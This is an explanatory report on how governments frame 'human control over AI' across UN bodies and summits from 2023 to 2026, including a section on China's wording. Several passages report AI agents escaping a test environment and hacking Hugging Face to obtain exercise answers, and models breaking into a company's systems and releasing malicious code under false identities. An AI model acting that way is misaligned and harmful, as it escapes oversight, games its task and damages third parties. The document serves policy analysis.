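# State positions on human control over AI in the UN Security Council and other multilateral forums

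## What states mean by human control over AI, and where they say it

Diplomats use "human control over AI" to mean that people should keep the power to decide, supervise or stop what an AI system does. Governments apply this demand to weapons, to the launch of nuclear missiles and to AI systems in general. They have discussed it in the UN Security Council since July 2023, when the Council first met on AI, as well as in the General Assembly, in weapons talks in Geneva and at a series of international AI summits. Almost no government rejects the demand, but they disagree on what it requires, who must meet it and which body should be responsible for ensuring that they do.

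Over four days in September 2026, governments used the same words to express very different positions on AI. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Støre and Stubb wrote that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and that UN members should explore a new international institution to set standards and enable verification. Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

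Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the same call and wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". His own emphasis was more modest. *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (AsiaOne, 2026) quoted him on the need for practical ways to build common ground. A month earlier, he had promised coalitions around practical safeguards, together with action at home (CNA, *NDR 2026*, 2026). On 24 September, Xi Jinping, whose country had not signed the call, used the phrase "always under human control" at the White House (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). According to the Chinese account relayed in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Donald Trump that their two countries could continue their own dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

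Norway and Singapore asked every UN member to consider a world institution, while China used nearly the same words to seek a conversation with one other government. All three used the phrase correctly, because it covers several subjects, and several arrangements count as control within each.

### Force, nuclear launch and AI in general

The oldest of these uses concerns whether a person or a machine decides to use force. An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but the phrase has no agreed definition. Nuclear launch is a narrower matter, since only a handful of governments have nuclear weapons and only a few people in each could order their use. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, addressed the two issues separately at the Security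 Council in September 2025. According to SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025), he asked for a ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons without human control and insisted that nuclear decisions stay with humans.

A year later, opening the General Assembly's debate, Guterres again said that life-and-death decisions must never pass to machines, but he also warned of "capability without oversight" in AI generally, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. The second warning is about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This can happen without a weapon or anyone who wishes harm. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a group of AI agents (programs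 that carry out tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models.

In practice, speakers mix these subjects. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb, explaining the call to journalists, named three worries: biological weapons that people make with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems in lethal operations. Only the cyberattacks clearly fit loss of control. The weapons question is about who decides, and the problem in the biological case is that the AI may do exactly what its user asks. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found an even wider range of subjects in the Council's debate of September 2025, where states moved between autonomous weapons, disinformation, online extremism, cyberattacks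 and unequal access to the technology. When a minister calls for human control in such a debate, listeners have to work out from the surrounding sentences what the minister wants people to control.

### Deciding, supervising, regulating

The word "control" is also ambiguous. Suppose an army uses a system that monitors a stretch of front line through drone cameras and intercepted radio signals. The system identifies a truck in a village as a rocket launcher and proposes a strike. What would it take for that strike to be under human control?

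One meaning of human control is that a human decides each act. The system proposes a target on an officer's screen, and nothing fires until the officer approves it. How strict this is depends largely on conditions that the rule leaves open. If the system sends eighty proposals an hour, the officer has forty-five seconds for each, and the screen may show a label and a confidence score but no footage of the target. An officer who approves all eighty under these conditions still formally meets the rule.

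In another arrangement, a human supervises the system and can intervene. A commander sets limits beforehand (this valley, these hours, this type of vehicle), and the system strikes within them unless the officer watching calls the strike off. This is useful against incoming missiles, where nobody could approve each shot in time. With the truck, stopping the strike depends on whether the officer notices the mistake in the seconds available, perhaps while watching several other systems.

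Under the last possibility, a state exercises control by regulating the developer. The law requires the manufacturer to test how often the system confuses trucks with launchers and to let outside evaluators examine it before the army may buy it. The manufacturer must also report every misidentification in the field, and a regulator can order the system out of service. The people who exercise this control work months before the strike or weeks after it, so they cannot stop it, though they might have prevented the error in every unit that uses the system.

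An army could work under all of these arrangements at once. But a government can claim human control if it has only the approving officer or only a strict testing law, so two governments with different rules can vote for the same sentence in a UN text without changing those rules.

The arrangements also suit some activities better than others. A nuclear launch is a single, rare act with enormous consequences, so it is natural to ask that a human decide it. An AI agent may take thousands of small steps through a computer network, too many for anyone to approve each one. Supervising the agent is also unreliable. In September 2026, OpenAI undertook to track and disclose behaviours including new ways for its models to evade oversight, according to AsiaOne. That leaves control by the developer, and the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call focused mainly on developers, asking for mandatory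 testing before deployment and independent evaluation.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks even this misdescribes the problem. In his view, reported by cash.ch in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, politicians are losing control over the companies, not over a technology. He argues that they could act now by enforcing existing European law and existing laws against hacking, while a world agreement would take years to negotiate. Existing law may not be enough, but if the companies are what must be controlled, governments have to settle whose regulator should do it. That question doesn't arise with an officer who approves strikes, because the officer already belongs to an army. The United States and China lead the development of AI, so for most other governments "regulate the developer" means either trusting a foreign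 regulator or building an international one, which is why the choice of forum matters so much to them.

### What a speech or a text can do in each forum

The Security Council has the most power and, for this subject, the highest threshold for using it. Under the UN Charter, it can take decisions that every UN member must carry out. A resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and can be vetoed by any of the five permanent ones: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both leading AI powers therefore have a veto. At the end of August 2025, *Artificial Intelligence* (Security Council Report, 2025) listed two meeting records and one statement among the Council's documents on the subject, but no resolution.

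Most of what the Council does on AI takes milder forms.

- At a briefing, invited speakers address the Council and its members respond. On 23 September 2026 France convened one at which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke, along with a co-founder of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.
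- At an open debate, states outside the Council may speak too. The one that South Korea chaired in September 2025 had the aim of giving member states a platform to exchange views, in the words of the concept for the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. It took place under the Council's general agenda item on maintaining peace and security.
- An Arria-formula meeting is informal. Council members call it, and it leaves no official record or decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation.
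- A presidential statement is a text that all fifteen members accept and the Council's president issues in their name. It carries political weight but does not bind states as a resolution can. In October 2024 the Council used one, which Switzerland drafted, to promise more systematic attention to scientific advances.

The Security Council presidency rotates monthly, and the president can make AI the subject of its signature event, as the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and France have all done. Holding a meeting on AI therefore takes little more than a willing president, but adopting a text requires agreement among governments. Security Council Report observed that they disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all, with some wanting it to anticipate threats and others preferring to leave the matter to the General Assembly and specialist bodies.

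In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. A majority can pass a resolution even if the countries that develop the technology object, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. Drafts are voted on first in committees where every member has a seat. The First Committee handles disarmament, including military AI, and the Second Committee handles economic questions. In November 2026 the Second Committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft was Russia's, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Abstentions do not count towards the result, so the draft passed with the support of about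 43% of the states that recorded a position.

The General Assembly can still use resolutions to create UN bodies, assign work to UN staff and commission reports. In December 2024, it adopted a resolution on military AI by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirming that international law applies in full to military uses of AI and asking the Secretary-General to gather states' views. The resolution did not require any military to change its weapons.

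The Assembly also hosts the general debate each September, in which leaders or ministers of nearly every country speak. They adopt nothing there, but their speeches are a fair gauge of attention. When the 2026 debate closed, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of 194 delegations, about two-thirds, had raised AI, up from five in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026). *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (Anews, 2026) gives a separate count of 122 countries. Rahman also said that AI drew more speakers than climate change, but this is less certain, because his spokesperson said the next day that nearly three-quarters of participants had raised climate. The count does not show how many of the 128 delegations spoke of human control, or in which sense.

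In Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have had a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons since 2016. They decide by consensus, so a delegation can keep a word it objects to out of the text. This makes a speech there closer to bargaining than a speech in New York. A new protocol would bind the states that joined it. Under the consensus rule, it would have the acceptance of the military powers taking part, but any one of them can block it.

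The AI summits, by contrast, produce declarations that governments can choose whether to sign and that are not legally binding. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. A parallel series on military AI began in The Hague in February 2023. The Finnish-Norwegian call did not come from a summit, but it is also non-binding and sets no technical thresholds, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Companies have no vote at the UN, but they can join voluntary agreements. In Paris on 9 November 2026, some of the largest AI companies joined governments in pledging to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

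### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, at a UN summit in New York, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. In it they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI open to all states. The UN General Assembly settled the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

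The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Panel reviews existing research and issues one summary report a year, which the Assembly wanted to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It also issues shorter thematic briefs when its members see a need, and published one on AI safety and loss of human control just before the 2026 general debate.

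According to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN offices reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The appointment was more contested than the founding resolution. On 12 February 2026 the United States, which objected to the Panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN's record, the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

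The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alongside an existing UN meeting. It was launched in New York in September 2025, and the General Assembly scheduled the first full session for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The agenda includes "robust human oversight" of AI systems, skills and computing power for developing countries, human rights, and open-source models. Each session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also seek common understandings among governments on priorities for governing AI.

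Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, and the General Assembly restricted both to the non-military domain. The Panel may study an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, but not military targeting systems or nuclear launch. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the effect at the Dialogue's launch, where delegates discussed growth, medicine, misinformation and human rights but left aside military uses, which the Security Council had debated the day before. A state that wants to raise human control in all its senses therefore has to do so in several bodies with different rules. The two new bodies are also provisional, since the Assembly may decide during its 2027–28 session whether to continue their terms of reference.

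## The Security Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council can take up military as well as civilian AI, unlike the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but it has no standing programme of work on AI. Each meeting took place because a government wanted it, usually the one holding the presidency that month, and the subject varied with the convener and current events.

### Disinformation and weapons, 2023 and 2024

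Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired it and said his government was interested in how AI would affect strategic stability and deterrence, and in who would be accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* shows how new the subject was to the delegates. ChatGPT had been released eight months earlier, and Guterres spoke at length about how such systems might worsen hate speech and disinformation. When members spoke of human control, they mostly meant that a person should make the decisions when autonomous weapons are used.

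The two outside briefers at the first meeting raised a different worry, loss of control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that governments could not leave AI development to companies, and that AI systems were open to misuse and prone to "chaotic or unpredictable behavior" (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). He asked for ways to test what the systems could do and where they failed. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that nobody should trust it to help people make decisions because it had no real understanding. Among the states, China perhaps came nearest to this worry when it said that AI should not become a "runaway horse".

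The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. He wanted states to condemn malicious uses of AI, such as hard-to-trace cyberattacks and the targeting of journalists, and he presented American work on common rules. Guterres said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for AI and that algorithms had reportedly helped to select targets, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. His main concern was human control over weapons, and he said states must at all costs avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons.

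Neither of the scientists who briefed that day argued for the other kind of control. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford proposed an international network of research centres. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed any existential risk, and he asked governments not to hinder open-source models. Twenty-one months later, the heads of two rival companies told the Council nearly the opposite. LeCun had spoken only of the AI of 2024, so the two statements do not strictly conflict, but they show how much the expert advice the Council receives depends on the year and on who is invited.

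### Two meanings in one debate, 2025

On 4 April 2025 Greece, France and South Korea held an Arria-formula meeting, with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors. They asked what the UN, including the Council, could do in practice about national and international initiatives on responsible AI. According to the UN's automatic transcript, which is not an official record, three people briefed the meeting. A Greek official responsible for strategic foresight warned that national policies would not be enough for AI agents that can decide and act independently. Charlotte Scaddan, of the UN's communications department, spoke about false information. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggested that the Council hold a yearly session to assess developments in AI and their implications for security, though the meeting had no power to adopt the idea.

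South Korea's open debate followed on 24 September 2025, under President Lee Jae-myung. According to the United Nations' summary, its concept paper covered generative models, systems that help commanders make decisions, and AI-enabled weapons. Guterres opened with four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity.

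Yoshua Bengio spoke next and used "control" in a different sense. He said scientists do not know how to make the most advanced AI reliably follow instructions, and that humans could permanently lose control of it if its abilities surpass theirs. He wanted governments to plan for this even if the probability was small. He also called for research into verification, arguing that countries that distrust each other will only keep agreements they can check. The UN's transcript and press account of his speech agree on the substance, and both list loss of control as one of three risks, alongside malicious use and the concentration of power. The third briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford, argued for smaller, cheaper models that more countries could build, and did not discuss any of these issues.

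Within an hour, speakers had used "human control" to mean both a soldier's decision and humanity's control over the technology. The debate produced no joint text to settle which meaning the Council intended.

### September 2026

The Council began that month with the least contentious AI topic, the technology's practical uses in preventing and resolving conflicts. It discussed these on 2 September in an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting without a formal record. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, mentions the dialogue as the latest sign of the Council's interest in AI.

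The meeting of 23 September, held under France's presidency, differed from the earlier ones. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained a month later, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), that he had been prompted by the summer's incidents. In the attack on Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models had been trying to get the answers to the exercise they had been set. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hugging Face's reconstruction counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude, supposedly cut off from the internet, had broken into a company's systems and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every such case.

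In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*, a European diplomat gave a more military reason for involving the Council: interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war. France also argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That argument concerns misuse, and would justify a meeting even if AI always obeyed people. Still, the Center on International Cooperation counts this as the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

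Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, briefed the Council along with three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Their requests overlapped most on incident reporting. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting it. Altman wanted fast, accurate reports, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new weaknesses. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim, went furthest, suggesting that companies be required to hand over full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did.

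Altman and Amodei both asked for common standards for testing frontier models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, Altman wanted standards that would measure a model's capabilities, assess its risks and establish whether its safeguards were adequate. Each government would decide how to write the standards into its own law. He thought the standards should not protect established companies or favour closed models over open ones. Amodei put more emphasis on checking, and wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states see what a model can do and whether others were keeping their commitments. He also thought governments should start with narrow agreements that every country could support, the first being a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

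The briefers disagreed about who should restrain the companies. Altman said that developers should not train a model without a very strong case that people can control it, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", though he called the risks bigger than any one company. Bengio was unimpressed by companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did, and told the ambassadors that "the race is not a law of nature". Stanciuc reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, under which a developer's own judgement would not be enough. Bengio knew that many people saw the companies' warnings as marketing, and answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

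Delangue also warned against describing AI in human terms and against imagery from science fiction. He thought the biggest danger was unequal access, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. As evidence, he cited his own engineers, who had turned to a Chinese model during the attack because comparable American tools had too many restrictions, The Indian Express reported. This is a real argument for open models, though Delangue had a commercial interest in making it, since Hugging Face's business is sharing them. Altman and Amodei had interests of their own, since standards a company helps to shape are easier for it to accept than a licence it may fail to get.

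By then, the object of control had changed. Xinhua paraphrased Altman as wanting to keep advanced AI under "meaningful human control". States and campaigners had coined the phrase for weapons, but he applied it to whether a company should build a system at all.

The governments disagreed in their replies. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* that Britain wanted one set of global standards, while the United States rejected any new global governance structure. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls. RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* that the meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. Barrot nevertheless called the meeting the first stage of a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible.

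### November 2026

The Council returned to war and peacemaking two months later, with an open debate on 24 November on "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". Latvia, which held the presidency that month, called the debate, and its president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired it. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) described the aim as working out how to use new technologies, from early warning to post-conflict recovery, while limiting their risks. The briefers were Guterres; Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross; Jenna Russo of the International Peace Institute, a think tank; and Frederick Humphries, a vice-president of Microsoft. Representatives of 85 states took part, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026), and the speeches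 ran into a second day.

Human control again meant mainly human control over weapons. Vietnam asked for meaningful human control in decisions on the use of force, according to VNA's *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026). India said that human judgement must stay central and that people must always bear responsibility for autonomous weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Saudi Arabia spoke of continued oversight and of disclosing what AI systems can and cannot do, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*. The shift towards loss of control is real, but loss of control has been the main subject of only one meeting, and the next convener chose a different one.

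### What Guterres has asked for

The Secretary-General briefed most of these meetings, and his requests fall into two groups with very different fates.

Some of his requests were for institutions. In July 2023 he welcomed calls for a new UN entity to support the governance of AI, and asked the Council to lead the way to common measures of transparency, accountability and oversight. In December 2024 he urged states to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue quickly, and they did so through the General Assembly within a year. In his speech to the Assembly on 22 September 2026, he said the leading AI countries should share information about emerging safety risks and cooperate on tests and safeguards. He also said all states should work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", as quoted in The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*.

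At the 2025 debate, the Secretary-General made his appeal on nuclear decisions and also called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons by 2026 (UN News, 2025). In November 2026, weeks before that deadline, he asked for negotiations on the treaty to begin at once. According to the Iranian site Javan Online, he also used that speech to call for direct lines of communication between states to prevent miscalculation, and said that when civilians die, the answer must never be that the algorithm did it.

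The contrast is partly due to the forum, because the General Assembly can create a panel by majority vote but cannot make a great power sign a weapons treaty.

### What the Council has adopted

None of the meetings described here is known to have led to a Council resolution or presidential statement. The closest the Council has come to a collective text on AI is still the October 2024 statement on scientific advances.

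A presidential statement on terrorism may add a little. The Council met on 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, and members were "set to adopt" their first statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks beforehand about which groups to name and about new language on technology. The briefers were expected to discuss how militants use AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit and to plan attacks. A statement on that subject would treat AI as a tool used by criminals, and would hardly address what people must decide themselves or how they keep control of a system that has stopped obeying them. But the dispute over the wording is informative, because the Council has agreed on terrorism far more often than on AI.

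On 31 December 2025, as its two-year Council term ended, Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international security, supported by France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* rightly treats the statement as a sign of growing attention. But it came from only four of the Council's fifteen members and does not bind the others, even politically.

### Whether repetition can make law

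The Center on International Cooperation argues in a paper subtitled "Aware but Unwired" that the Council matters more than this record suggests, because its debates help to form customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states without a treaty. According to the paper, states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates and Assembly resolutions, and the Secretary-General repeats them in his reports. This repetition builds up the two things that custom requires, which are a general practice among states and their belief that the law requires it.

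Custom requires both state practice, meaning what states generally and consistently do, and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law obliges them to do it. Suppose most navies let foreign merchant ships pass along their coasts. This is custom only if they do it because they think the ships have a right to pass, rather than as a favour. If it is custom, a government that closes its waters to the ships breaks the law even if it never signed a treaty.

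By this standard, a speech in favor of human control is weak evidence. Statements can count as practice, but so do an army's orders and weapons, which may contradict them. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan told Borenstein and Peltz that in August 2026 a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, had picked a target autonomously and killed three Ukrainians. It is even harder to show that a state believes the law requires human control. A minister who says that humans *should* control the use of force is recommending a rule, not saying that the law already contains it. Guterres's calls for a treaty suggest that he sees a gap in the law, and his reports are not state practice.

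Open objections further weaken the argument for a custom. Under the usual doctrine, a state that clearly and persistently objects while a custom is forming is exempt from it, but other states are not. However, in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice also required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For frontier AI, those states surely include the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If the proposed custom is that developers must accept international oversight, open objection from the country with the leading developers may prevent the custom from forming at all.

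The case for human control over weapons is better, because hardly any state speaks against the principle, but the principle is vague. India, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia can each endorse some form of it without agreeing on what an officer must see or decide before a strike, and a court could not easily find a breach of a duty that nobody has specified. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons is also a discouraging precedent. The Court considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions that called the use of these weapons illegal. Many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained, and the Court found that they showed deep concern but fell short of establishing *opinio juris*.

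The Center also makes a more modest claim than its legal one, that repetition makes some positions harder to defend politically and prepares language for a later treaty. That seems right to me as a matter of diplomacy, and it doesn't depend on customary international law.

### Five gaps

The same paper lists five practical reasons why the Council talks about AI and does so little with it.

1. The Council has no regular source of technical advice. It hears experts when a president invites them.
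2. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries, which is where it deals with actual wars.
3. Its mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI has a part in an attack, especially if private companies or opaque systems stand between the order and the damage.
4. Members have barely worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The Council must make such a finding before it can impose sanctions or authorise force.
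5. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation, peacekeeping and the monitoring of sanctions.

The Center says that the Council already has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them. The earlier meetings support this, because speakers had already proposed several of the remedies. At a meeting in December 2024, France asked the Council to take AI into account when it monitors sanctions, and Switzerland described a tool it had helped develop for analysing the records of Council meetings. UNIDIR's annual session, proposed in April 2025, would partly close the first gap and is much like the recurring briefings the Center recommends.

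A new subsidiary body or agenda item would need consensus among the permanent members, and the Center does not see one. It expects the permanent members developing military AI to resist regulation of it, and thinks the Council could more easily begin with the use of AI to support prevention and peacekeeping. That use featured prominently in both the private dialogue of 2 September and Latvia's debate in November.

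## China: AI under human control, with rules made through the UN

Since July 2023, China has made much the same two demands at the Security Council's formal meetings on AI, that people keep AI under control and that all states write the rules together at the UN. Its diplomats usually make both demands in one speech, along with complaints about American trade policy and offers of help to poorer countries.

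China was interested in the subject before the Council's first formal meeting on AI. During its Council presidency in 2021, it held an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. Zhang Jun, its ambassador to the UN in 2023, credited that meeting with first bringing technologies such as AI to the Council's attention.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, Zhang argued that ethics should come first and that states needed norms and laws to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He was more specific about safety and controllability. Governments should set up ways to warn of risks and respond to them, and "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He also wanted no autonomous killing by machines, testing throughout a system's life, and a guarantee that people could "press the stop button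 at critical moments". Leading companies, he said, should make clear who is responsible for what and avoid developing technology that may have serious negative consequences.

Zhang's demand about risks beyond human control is broader than the image of the runaway horse, which describes an AI that no longer obeys people. The demand also covers uncontrollable harm from an AI that does obey. If somebody used an obedient model to design a virus, for example, the epidemic might be impossible to stop. Zhang singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as a significant threat to peace.

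In October 2023 Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chinese diplomats have cited ever since. It asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2025), Fu, who succeeded Zhang at the UN, says the Initiative means that everyone should discuss and promote the governance of AI and share the benefits. His summary does not mention human control.

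Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closest to a definition in September 2024, when he committed China to "safe and controllable" AI. He explained this as technology that people can supervise, trace and trust, Xinhua reported in *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony* (2024). The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also includes safety and controllability among its goals, according to Fudan University, along with development, fairness and AI for good.

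In the Security Council in December 2024, Fu called for AI in general to be safe, reliable, fair and "under control", but he spoke of *human* control when he turned to military technology, according to the UN transcript. He also recalled that Xi and President Biden had just affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025 the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked states in a single sentence to keep AI under human control and to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, according to the UN transcript.

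China addressed loss of control most directly on 15 September 2026, outside the Council. Journalists asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about warnings from people in the American AI industry, some of whom thought AI might kill everyone within a decade. Guo said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

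Eight days later Fu spoke at the Council meeting that France had called on this danger. In Xinhua's Chinese account, he spoke most strongly about control when discussing military AI. He said states should develop it cautiously, avoid an arms race and ensure that humans always hold the final decision. For AI in general, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with "endogenous and derivative" risks, meaning roughly those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use.

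By contrast, when the Council debated technology and security at sea on 29 October, Fu asked states to guard against cyberattacks, data leaks and autonomous systems that go out of control, according to China's *Science and Technology Daily*. In Latvia's debate on conflict resolution on 24 November, he also said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Other speakers in that debate applied human control mainly to weapons.

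### What each phrase covers

| Phrase | Where China used it | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks beyond human control must not occur | Zhang, July 2023, on AI in general | Prevention of harm that nobody could contain, whether AI or its users cause it | Which risks count, and who judges |
| Safe and controllable | Most statements since 2023, on AI and other technology | Systems that people can supervise and trace, and protection against abuse | Whether the user, the company or the state holds the control |
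| Always under human control | The 2023 Initiative; Ma in 2025; Fu in November 2026 | AI that continues to obey people | Whether people must approve each act, supervise, or only regulate the developer |
| Humans hold the final decision | Fu, September 2026, on military AI | A person with the last word | What the person must know, and how much time they need |
| Getting out of control | Guo, September 2026, on AI in general | Prompt safeguards against loss of control | Which safeguards, and for which systems |

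These differences would matter in a case like that of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents plainly violated the demand that AI stay under human control, but a rule about the final decision in military AI would not have covered them because they made no military decision.

"Safe and controllable" is the phrase most open to interpretation. In 2014 China's banking regulator used the same Chinese term for the computer equipment it wanted banks to buy, and foreign suppliers took the rule as a preference for Chinese products. There, "controllable" meant that China did not have to depend on or distrust the equipment's maker. The Council speeches do not limit the term to that sense, but a Chinese official hears it with this history in mind, and a foreign diplomat reading the English translation probably does not.

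### The UN as the main channel

Zhang supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN in 2023. By December 2024, Fu was saying the UN should become the "main channel" for governing AI, on the grounds that it is the most universal and authoritative organisation of governments. China also wants the Security Council involved. In 2025, Ma called the Council's role indispensable, and *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes the Council as "duty-bound" to assist. A day after the debate, Ma welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as a significant step forward (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

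China has reasons to prefer the UN. It holds a veto in the Security Council, and developing countries, whose cause it champions, are a large majority in the General Assembly. It has less influence elsewhere, and it is not a member of the G7, which wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023.

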